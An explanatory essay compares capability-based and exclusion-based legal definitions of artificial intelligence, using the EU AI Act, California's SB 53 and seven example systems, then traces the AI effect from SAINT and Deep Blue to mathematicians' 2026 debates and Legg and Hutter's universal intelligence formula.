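# Defining artificial intelligence by capabilities or by excluding rule-based software

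## What a definition of AI has to decide

Artificial intelligence (AI) usually refers to computer systems that perform tasks people associate with human thought, such as playing chess, diagnosing an illness or answering questions in plain language. John McCarthy and colleagues introduced the term in 1955, and no definition has won general acceptance since. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) collects a dozen from computer scientists, lawyers and governments. Many people define AI by what a system can do. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, wrote in 1969 of machines doing things that "would require intelligence if done by men". Others define it by how a system works, which in practice means excluding software that only follows rules written by people.

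### Duties that depend on the definition

When a legislature attaches duties to the term "AI", the definition determines who must test a system, report on it or stop using it, and who is exempt. It matters little to a researcher which definition a colleague prefers.

The European Union's AI Act applies to "AI systems", so most of its rules don't cover a tool that falls outside its definition of that phrase. The top fine, for prohibited uses, is 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025). But the European Commission, in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), expects the vast majority of AI systems to have no obligations under the Act, because the duties apply only to certain uses. Whether a use is risky matters under the Act only if the system meets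 the definition.

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers a much narrower set of systems. It concerns frontier models, which *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) described as "the largest and most powerful" AI systems. The statute starts with foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many different tasks. It then adds a minimum amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Other laws and developers set the boundary elsewhere.

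A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, a policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its most capable models. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, that trigger extra assessment or safeguards. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law encourages but does not require reports of similar incidents involving foundation models that don't qualify as frontier models.

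New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 with a shorter deadline of 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, large developers covered by the law must also register with the state, and penalties run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A definition can also determine which models a court may halt. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would let the US Department of Commerce ask a judge to stop a covered model that posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

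People also argue about the definition of AI in ordinary disputes. The mobile operator Yettel Bulgaria sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer replied that the company's automatic calculation of fees fell under the AI Act's rules on explaining decisions, as Inside Global Tech reported in *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). The Sofia District Court sent 17 questions to the EU's Court of Justice. One of them, printed in the Official Journal's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), was whether a judge may demand the source code behind the bills. If the program only multiplied usage by a tariff, few engineers would call it AI. The Court of Justice rejected a second request, in a case between the same parties, as manifestly inadmissible without answering its substance, as the Official Journal's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*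 (2026) records. The Sofia court has also asked whether "high-risk AI system" covers a program that simulates a road accident from data an expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026).

Unclear definitions cost money even without lawsuits. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes companies that comply out of caution with rules that do not apply to them, and others that break rules they did not know applied.

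### Where a program's behaviour comes from

Rule-based software follows instructions that people wrote and derives none of its behaviour from data. In a payroll calculator, for example, a programmer writes rules that pay the basic rate for the first 40 hours in a week and one and a half times that rate for further hours, then deduct 20% in tax. For someone who works 45 hours at $20 an hour, the program adds $800 and $150, subtracts $190 and prints $760, and anyone can read the rules to see why.

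A learning system derives at least part of its behaviour from data or experience, through a process called training. For example, the makers of a spam filter might collect 500 e-mails that users marked as spam and 500 marked as genuine, and find the word "prize" in 90 of the spam messages and 2 of the genuine ones. A simple filter would calculate from those counts that the word multiplies the odds of spam by 45, a number no programmer chose. If the same code were trained on the mail of a lottery company, where "prize" is an everyday word, it would calculate a different number and sort messages differently.

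An expert system uses an inference engine, a general program for combining rules, to draw conclusions from facts and rules that human experts supply. One doctor might contribute the rule that fever with a stiff neck suggests meningitis, and another the rule that suspected meningitis calls for a lumbar puncture. The system would then recommend a lumbar puncture for a patient with a fever and a stiff neck, although neither doctor wrote a rule directly linking those symptoms to that procedure. With several hundred rules, the system may reach conclusions that surprise the experts who supplied all of its knowledge. Strictly speaking, it is still rule-based software, since it learns nothing from data. It is harder to say whether it belongs in the same category as the payroll calculator.

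### Two kinds of definition

A capability definition includes a system because of what it can do, however people built it. An exclusion definition leaves out systems whose behaviour comes entirely from rules people wrote. A system's abilities are a poor guide to how people built it, and vice versa. For example, a chess program can beat grandmasters using rules its programmers wrote by hand, while a spam filter that learned everything from data performs one routine task.

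Because the questions are separate, a legislator can ask both. Schuett sorts the causes of AI risk into technical approaches ("how it is made"), applications ("what it is used for") and capabilities ("what it can do"), and recommends combining them. One of the paper's examples, a rule for police facial recognition systems that use supervised learning (training on labelled examples), combines an application with a technical approach. California's definition of a frontier model combines how the model was made (its broad training data and training compute) with a capability (adaptability to many tasks). Although compute describes how a model was made, legislators use it as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

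The EU's definition is harder to classify. Its central condition is that an AI system "infers" how to generate its outputs. Engineers often use "inference" to mean running a trained model, but the legal sense also covers deriving models or algorithms from data or from knowledge that people have encoded. An explanatory recital excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", which makes this an exclusion definition. The exclusion does not cover every expert system, as that phrase alone would seem to, because the same recital lists inference from encoded knowledge among the techniques that make a system AI. The European Commission accordingly counts early medical expert systems as AI, because they reason from their rules to new conclusions.

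The Commission also tests capability to some extent, by excluding systems that learn from data if a basic statistical rule could match their performance. Its example is predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

### Seven test systems

Seven systems are enough to show where the definitions agree and where they differ. The systems include a payroll calculator, a spam filter and a medical expert system.

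The fourth is a chess program that searches through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores each position at the end with a formula its programmers wrote, perhaps nine points for a queen and five for a rook. It then chooses the move that leaves it best off if the opponent always makes the most damaging reply, a procedure called minimax. The programmers wrote all the rules the program follows but did not specify which moves it should play.

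The fifth is a credit score from logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The method multiplies each of a borrower's characteristics by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total *z* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose *z* is −2, plus 0.8 for each missed payment, minus 0.3 for each year in the current job. A borrower with three missed payments and two years in the job gets *z* = −0.2, or about a 45% chance of default. The weights are learned from records of past borrowers, so this is a learning system. But once a lender has the weights, a clerk could apply the formula with a calculator, and the written formula looks much like the payroll rules.

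A large language model, the sixth, learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of writing, and in doing so becomes able to translate, summarise, write programs and do many other tasks that nobody specified individually. The seventh, an agent, is a language model joined to hand-written code that passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a payment system, returns the results to the model and repeats the cycle. Its makers wrote some of its behaviour, and training produced the rest. SB 53 makes some allowance for such combinations. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

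| System | Where its behaviour comes from | Position under the European Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll calculator | Rules people wrote | Outside, as basic data processing |
| Chess program | Rules people wrote, plus search | Outside, as a classical heuristic |
| Medical expert system | Experts' rules and an inference engine | Inside, with some doubt |
| Credit score | A standard formula with weights from data | Unclear, perhaps outside |
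| Spam filter | Labelled e-mails | Inside |
| Large language model | Very large amounts of text | Inside |
| Agent | A trained model and hand-written code | Not discussed, but it contains a model that is inside |

The guidelines are not binding, and the doubtful rows show how hard it is to sort systems. The Commission lists search among the techniques that make a system AI, but excludes a chess program that works by searching. It counts medical expert systems as AI in one paragraph and refers to "non-AI medical device expert systems" in another. Its remarks on logistic regression appear in a passage on speeding up established optimisation methods, so a lender could argue either way about whether a credit score counts as AI. The Commission also treats long use as a sign that a system does no more than basic data processing, which comes close to writing the AI effect (the tendency to stop calling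 a technique AI once it works reliably) into law.

Data-protection law can apply to a credit score without anyone having to decide whether the score is AI. In the SCHUFA case, which EU Law Radar summarises in *Case C-245/25, DZI*, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

### What makes a legal definition good

A definition is over-inclusive when it covers systems the law was not meant for, and under-inclusive when it misses systems the law was meant for. Minsky's phrase is over-inclusive because it covers a payroll calculator, since a clerk doing the same job by hand surely needs some intelligence. As an example of under-inclusive definitions, Schuett points to those that require a system to achieve its goals. They would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, although that is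 the kind of car that most needs regulation.

The harm done by an over-inclusive or under-inclusive definition depends on the purpose of the law. Leaving out the credit score does no harm in a statute about biological weapons but could ruin one about discrimination in lending. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, say that different AI policies call for different inclusion criteria. For frontier regulation, Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, calls over-inclusion a compliance tax on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and says under-inclusion lets dangerous models escape regulation.

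Schuett derives the ban on over-inclusion from the principle that a law should do no more than its aim requires, and the ban on under-inclusion from the need for laws to work. The paper adds four further criteria, including precision and understandability. Precision means that people can determine clearly whether a given case falls under the definition. The Australian government's first description of frontier AI, "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", would not be precise enough if it became law as it stands. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), ministers announced the duties before settling any thresholds. Understandability means that people without expert knowledge can, at least in principle, apply the definition. Schuett goes on to advise legislators against using the term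 AI to set a law's scope at all.

Practicability means that the people who use the definition can apply it with little effort and with information they normally have. A court could not practically run a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, every time a party disputed whether a product was AI. Durability, which Schuett calls flexibility, means that the definition survives technical progress. US export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the threshold, officials raised it repeatedly, and eventually the unit of measurement became obsolete. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cites this history as a warning about fixed thresholds.

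A definition that does well on one criterion can do badly on another. Schuett rates capability definitions as precise, practicable and durable, but the Institute for Law & AI's paper finds capabilities far harder to measure than compute. The two assessments concern different capabilities. Schuett's main example is whether a machine can physically manipulate its surroundings, which usually has a yes or no answer. How much a language model would help someone attack a power grid is a matter of degree, and testers can disagree about it.

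Definitions also differ in how early a developer can apply them. California has told its Department of Technology to review the state's frontier definitions every year and to prefer ones that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer learn early, if possible before training, whether the law will apply. A developer can estimate its training compute in advance, but it generally cannot measure what a model can do until the model exists.

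## How tasks moved from AI to ordinary software

John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon named the field in August 1955, when they asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They described the problem as making a machine behave in "ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". They did not require any particular technique. Their topics included language, abstraction, self-improvement and "neuron nets", an ancestor of today's learning systems.

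Minsky defined AI as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. The definition comes from the 1968 collection *Semantic Information Processing*, though some writers date it to 1969. Read literally, it means that a task that counts as AI will always count as AI. If a person needs intelligence to solve a calculus problem, a program that solves it is AI, however familiar such programs become.

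Elaine Rich's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1983) defined the field as the study of how to make computers do things "at which, at the moment, people are better". Rich acknowledged that this definition was somewhat ephemeral, since a task stops counting as AI once computers do it better than people. She also didn't specify which people to compare computers with, and a program may outperform most doctors but not the best specialist. Some legal definitions of frontier models change in a similar way as the best available models improve.

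In *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) describe AI as the popular name for a wide range of computer tools that do increasingly difficult mental work, including many tasks that only people could once do. Unlike Rich, they still count a task as AI after machines have learned to do it.

### Five tasks that lost the name

Integration, the reverse of differentiation in calculus, attracted early researchers because students have no single recipe for it. They learn a set of tricks and a feel for which one to try. In 1961 James Slagle, a doctoral student of Minsky's at MIT, finished SAINT, a program that worked in much the same way, using rules he had written. To integrate x⁴/(1 − x²)^(5/2), for example, it could substitute x = sin y, which turns the problem into the integral of tan⁴ y. Substituting z = tan y then gives the integral of z⁴/(1 + z²), which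 equals z² − 1 + 1/(1 + z²), and each term has a standard integral. When several substitutions looked possible, SAINT kept track of the resulting problems and tried the simplest-looking one first. It solved 84 of 86 test problems, most of them from MIT's first-year examinations.

Another MIT student, Joel Moses, showed in 1967 that a program could usually recognise the type of problem and go straight to a suitable method, with little search. In 1969 Robert Risch published a procedure that determines, for a broad class of functions, whether the integral can be written in terms of familiar functions, and finds it if so. Moses and colleagues built a general algebra system, Macsyma, and in the 1980s companies began selling Maple and Mathematica as mathematical software. By then people working on such programs called their subject computer algebra and had their own conferences and journals.

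Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem "to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Its custom chips searched up to 200 million positions a second. They scored positions with a formula that its engineers had largely tuned by hand with help from grandmasters. Deep Blue also used statistics from about 700,000 grandmaster games to guide its opening moves, so it was not purely rule-based.

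IBM was among those who declined to call Deep Blue artificial intelligence. On its website, the company asked whether the chess computer used AI and gave "no" as the short answer. McCarthy had long compared the role of chess in AI research to that of the fruit fly in genetics. He complained that chess programmers had made their programs faster without learning much about intelligence, like geneticists who spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing.

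Text recognition also came to be seen as ordinary software, but it took a different technical path. In the late 1950s Oliver Selfridge, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop, proposed a system in which many small programs would each check for a feature of a letter and signal how strongly it was present. The US Post Office began using machines to read addresses in 1965. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network on 7,291 handwritten digits from postal codes, and by the late 1990s banks were using a later version of that network to read cheques. Office workers came to think of text recognition as a feature of their scanners, although the scanners increasingly relied on learned behaviour.

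Speech recognition also moved from AI to ordinary software. In 1971 the US military research agency later called DARPA began funding AI laboratories to build systems that could understand about 1,000 words. At IBM, Frederick Jelinek's group treated the task as a problem in probability. Given a recorded sound *A*, their method looks for the words *W* that make P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*) as large as possible. Suppose P(*A* | *W*) is 0.0006 for "wreck a nice beach" and 0.0005 for "recognise speech", but people say "recognise speech" 50 times as often. The program prints "recognise speech". This approach needed large amounts of data and little theory of language, and engineers developed it alongside signal processing. Dragon Systems sold dictation software based on it to the public in 1997.

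Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published A*, now one of the standard algorithms for route planning, in 1968 while working on Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The algorithm adds the distance already travelled to an estimate of the distance remaining, and explores the point with the lowest total first. For example, it tries a junction 4 km along the route and 6 km in a straight line from the destination (a total of 10 km) before one 3 km along and 9 km away (12 km). When MapQuest began giving driving directions on the web in 1996, its users thought of them as maps, not AI, although AI textbooks still teach A*.

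### Expert systems and the AI winters

Expert systems were the field's main commercial product in the 1980s. In 1965, Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and colleagues at Stanford had begun DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Stanford's MYCIN followed in the 1970s, with several hundred rules for choosing antibiotics. In a 1979 evaluation on ten cases of meningitis, outside specialists judged 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five Stanford medical faculty members given the same cases. But doctors never used MYCIN routinely. Digital Equipment Corporation had more success with XCON, which checked that customers' computer orders included every necessary part and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.

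Companies then found that large sets of rules were expensive to maintain, and the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987. Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office that year, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut their funding. This downturn was the second of two long slumps that researchers call AI winters. The first followed cuts in the United States and a critical 1973 report to the British government by the mathematician James Lighthill.

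The technique survived under the name "business rules". An insurer might now write a rule that sends an application to a human underwriter if the driver is under 25 and the car has more than 200 horsepower. A business-rule engine combines this rule with hundreds of others, much as an expert system would. Some of these engines use versions of the Rete algorithm, which Charles Forgy developed in the 1970s for the kind of rule language that XCON's programmers used. The algorithm stores partial matches so that the program does not have to recheck every rule when one fact changes. The French company ILOG, founded in 1987, moved from selling tools for AI programmers to selling rule engines. IBM bought ILOG in 2009 and marketed its rule engine for managing business decisions.

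Researchers also avoided the name "AI", applying instead for money to work on machine learning, knowledge-based systems or informatics. John Markoff of the *New York Times* reported in 2005 that some had feared being "viewed as wild-eyed dreamers". The philosopher Nick Bostrom said in 2006 that once something becomes "useful enough and common enough it's not labeled AI anymore".

By the late 2010s, being known as an AI company had become an advantage. The investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups that others had classed as AI companies, and reported in 2019 that it found no evidence that AI played an important part in 40% of them. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. A company's choice of label in either period is therefore weak evidence of how its software works.

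The term "AI" has also moved towards ordinary software. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a time when researchers were already using "AI" for programs that did single tasks, such as reading handwriting or playing chess. On this account, laypeople saw little intelligence in these programs, so researchers needed a new term for what "AI" had originally meant. If that is right, some tasks that supposedly stopped being called AI had never been called that outside the laboratory.

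### Four versions of the AI effect

In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck called the AI effect an "odd paradox". Practical successes "were soon assimilated into whatever application domain they were found to be useful in", which left AI researchers with the unsolved problems. Minsky similarly observed that a useful discovery in AI soon became a speciality with its own name. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that whenever researchers worked out a piece of intelligence, people dismissed it as just a computation.

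The best-known version is Tesler's theorem, which Douglas Hofstadter quoted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". In *CV*, an online list of adages and coinages, the computer scientist Larry Tesler gives his original wording, from about 1970, as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The difference matters when defining AI because Hofstadter's wording is about the name of a field, which can change because someone renames a department or product, while Tesler's is about a quality that people ascribe to minds. Many people call a spam filter AI but deny that it is intelligent, and they can do so consistently.

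*Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024) describes a dinner at which the entrepreneur Aleks Jakulin praised the new language models but insisted that they were clearly not intelligent. The post treats this as a question of semantics, which ordinary usage settles and nobody can fix by decree. Legislators do define words in statutes, but a court interpreting an undefined word will often start from ordinary usage, and the usage of "AI" has changed repeatedly.

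### Why the name moved

Tesler blamed human vanity. He argued that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence. The comparison with animals is useful because programming and marketing can't explain why people discount what animals do. When Jane Goodall reported in 1960 that chimpanzees made tools, Louis Leakey replied that scientists would have to redefine "tool", redefine "man", or accept chimpanzees as human. If people raise the standard for both animals and machines, bias in favour of humans is a plausible reason.

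Bias explains less about why the five tasks came to be seen as ordinary software. It may have influenced reactions to Deep Blue, since chess had long been a mark of cleverness, but few drivers can have seen a navigation system as a threat to human uniqueness. Bias also doesn't explain why makers of expert systems stopped using the flattering name "AI" for their own products, which they did because customers no longer trusted it.

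McCorduck and Minsky's explanation, that other fields absorbed the work, fits those products better. Integration became part of mathematical software, and route planning became part of maps. Specialists had their own names for the work, and users wanted a result regardless of which field produced it. The explanation also fits text and speech recognition, although they came to depend on learning. This suggests that a task can stop being called AI whether or not people wrote its rules. Absorption fits Deep Blue poorly, because the machine had no customers whose business could absorb it, and IBM retired it after the match.

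Chess is the best example of a justified correction. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. After Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." It was reasonable for him to change his mind, because a machine that could do nothing but play chess had proved wrong a belief he had stated in advance. He would have been biased if he had kept that belief and invented a new reason to discount the machine.

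Deep Blue showed only that a program could play superb chess without general intelligence, which leaves open whether such a program is AI. It still qualifies under Minsky's definition, because people who play chess well do so by thinking. Moses and Risch similarly showed that integration could be done with much less trial and error than SAINT used. But MYCIN's test results gave no reason to think that choosing antibiotics had always been easy.

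Mihai Nadin, who researches anticipation at the University of Texas at Dallas, gives a general reason not to call a machine intelligent just because it succeeds at a task. In *Knowledge vs. intelligence amid the hype and hysteria over AI* (2023), he argues that AI's accomplishments amount to high-performance data processing. In *Intelligence at any price?* (2023), he proposes comparing machines with living things by how much energy and data they use. *Brute force computation and intelligence* (2023) turns these measures into a test, under which a machine is intelligent if it performs a task with no more energy and data than a living creature needs. A machine that matches the creature's performance but uses more energy or data is relying on brute force.

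Nadin's test gives a principled reason to deny that Deep Blue was intelligent, because its hardware filled two large cabinets, whereas a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Language models do badly on data, since their makers train them on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But in 2009 a program called Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9½ points out of 10 while running on a mobile phone, which draws only a few watts. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second. On energy, at least, chess programs went from failing the test to passing it in the same years that people came to think of them as ordinary software. The payroll calculator passes easily, because a chip uses far less energy than a clerk to multiply hours by wages. Nadin's test can therefore support IBM's answer about Deep Blue, but it can't justify the wider pattern, in which programs tend to stop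 being called AI as they become cheap and common.

### Mathematicians' reactions in 2026

Mathematics is a harder test of this pattern. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that on 8 September the company announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, using thousands of AI agents over 88 hours. Mathematicians have not responded by deciding that these problems never required much intelligence, as happened with chess.

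Some reactions to AI in mathematics come close to the AI effect. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that if celebrated problems turn out not to be especially hard for AI, that "would itself be a discovery", because people would have learned that enough computing power can replace what they took for exceptional human ingenuity. Nguyen welcomes this, and it is the same justified correction applied to harder problems. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) is closer to the classic AI effect, since it describes what machines now produce as a real but narrow part of mathematics that was always the "residue" of the work rather than its product.

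Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, responded differently in a declaration that Terence Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", but object that companies treat solving problems as the goal, when it is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They do not question whether the models are AI or call them mere calculators.

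They say that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until, ideally, a student could learn them from a textbook. Companies can now rush to announce a solution before anyone has isolated its methods or credited earlier work. According to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper contains little of the explanation that mathematicians normally provide. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compares such results to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

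The medallists' view resembles Hofstadter's change of mind about chess, since in both cases an achievement stopped being a reliable sign of something else. Hofstadter concluded that chess had not required thought, while the medallists conclude that a proof may bring less understanding than it used to. Their conclusion is about the value of a proof and doesn't downgrade the machine's abilities.

Mathematicians stressed the importance of understanding before machines began to beat them at proofs. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a remark by Bill Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding" and not theorems by themselves. Bessis published the essay in April, months before the Navier–Stokes result, and Thurston made the same case in a well-known essay of 1994.

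The way the profession works gives the sceptic better evidence. M. Levent Doğan, whose reply to the declaration appears beside Nguyen's, agrees that understanding matters but points out that universities have always judged mathematicians by their papers. Doğan finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), admits fearing for mathematicians' jobs and says that recent statements often conflate such fears with the purpose of research.

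Not all mathematicians rank understanding above solving problems. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes a spectrum from people who want understanding so that they can solve problems to people who solve problems in order to understand. Gowers, who is also a Fields medallist, did not want to tell a large fraction of the profession that their temperament was wrong. His own group in Cambridge had tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how humans do it, and language models have now proved such theorems without the group's insights. He accepts this as a defeat for one of the group's main aims and does not look for a reason to discount the theorems.

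In 2000, Gowers predicted a version of the moving boundary. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes his forecast that computers would go on doing "the boring bits", but that these "would not be quite as boring as they are now". Gowers expected this golden age to be short, because he thought that within a century computers would be good enough at proving theorems to transform pure research entirely.

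Andrew Ng, a doctoral student in Bonn (not the AI entrepreneur), proposes in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (2026) to redefine a mathematician as someone who strives to understand how humans understand mathematics. Under that definition, mathematicians would still have work to do even if a machine proved every open conjecture. Tao went further than the declaration in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, saying that more "blind optimization" of problem-solving alone would harm mathematics, The Indian Express reported in *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

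The AI effect fits these reactions only in part. A clearer test will come if models learn to explain their proofs as well as good lecturers do. If mathematicians then decide that explanation was never what mattered either, they will be doing what Tesler described.

### Rule-based methods in early AI

In 1956, Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist, the first program to make much impression in AI, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. It used hand-written rules of logic and search strategies. SAINT, A* and MYCIN came from the same tradition. Some researchers favoured learning from the beginning, but hand-written rules and search were central to the field for much of the time between the mid-1950s and the late 1980s. A definition of AI that excluded them would have made little sense to researchers at the time.

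Mathematicians still use the older meaning. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (June 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, counted both "symbolic and neural methods" as artificial intelligence. Symbolic methods manipulate explicit statements according to rules, as SAINT did.

A definition that excludes rule-based software reflects only one of the changes in this history. Under such a definition, text recognition is still AI because text recognition systems learn from examples, although most of their users stopped thinking of them as AI years ago. SAINT is not AI under this definition. The EU's guidelines divide the early work further by excluding chess programs that search but including some expert systems. The historical meaning of "artificial intelligence" does not support excluding rule-based software, though legislators may have good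 reasons to do so.

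## The case for defining AI by what it can do

People who prefer capability definitions focus on consequences. If a hospital's software recommends a drug, the recommendation helps or harms the patient just as much whether it came from a rule that a doctor wrote or from a pattern in old records. Schuett quotes law professors Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley, who say the law needs rules about unsafe driving, not a rule for deciding whether a partly self-driving car is a robot.

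Techniques also change faster than laws. If a 1985 law had defined AI as software with an inference engine, it would have covered the expert systems of the day but missed nearly everything people now call AI, including language models. In *How VADER is your AI?*, Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024) make technology neutrality one of their requirements for a legal definition. They borrow it from data-protection laws such as the EU's GDPR, which protects personal data whatever technology a company uses to process them.

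A company can also avoid a definition based on technique by changing its technique. Schuett's sample rule applies to police facial recognition systems that use supervised learning. A supplier could train its system on unlabelled photographs and argue that the rule no longer applied, although the police could still use the system to identify the same people. If the rule instead covered any system that identifies people by their faces, the supplier could avoid it only by making the system worse or making it look worse in tests.

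### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The most explicit capability definition is a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). The paper collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It counts anything that chooses actions as an agent, including a person pressing buttons, so the term covers much more than language models with tools. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent earns a dollar if it guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

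The universal intelligence of an agent π, written Υ(π), is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum Σ runs over every environment μ in a set E, which contains all the environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about a millionth.

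There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. A sensible person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

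Specialized programs score badly under this weighting. If E contained only a 5-bit guessing game and a 12-bit board game, a program that earned the full reward at the board game and nothing at guessing would score 1/4,096. A mediocre learner that earned half the reward at guessing and nothing at the board game would score 1/64, or 64 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

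The formula contains no term for whether an agent learned or who wrote its rules, so the agent's construction affects the score only through the rewards it earns. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would be highly intelligent if it earned high rewards across enough environments. Unlike Nadin, they also reject efficiency as part of the definition. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

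In practice an agent has to adapt to score well, because nobody tells it which environment it is in. A payroll calculator does not respond to rewards, so it would score badly.

### Tests that stand in for the formula

Nobody can compute Υ. Finding K(μ) requires checking every program shorter than the best one known, but some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them. Legg and Hutter therefore propose testing an agent on a large sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that also counts running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops this idea into a practical test. José Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-Test rates letter puzzles by a similar measure. Continuing "a, d, g, j" (the answer is m) has a complexity of 9, and continuing "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d" (the answer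 is d) has a complexity of 14.

Even the pure formula depends on choices. K varies somewhat with the programming language, so changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Without Occam's razor, someone has to decide on other grounds how much each task counts.

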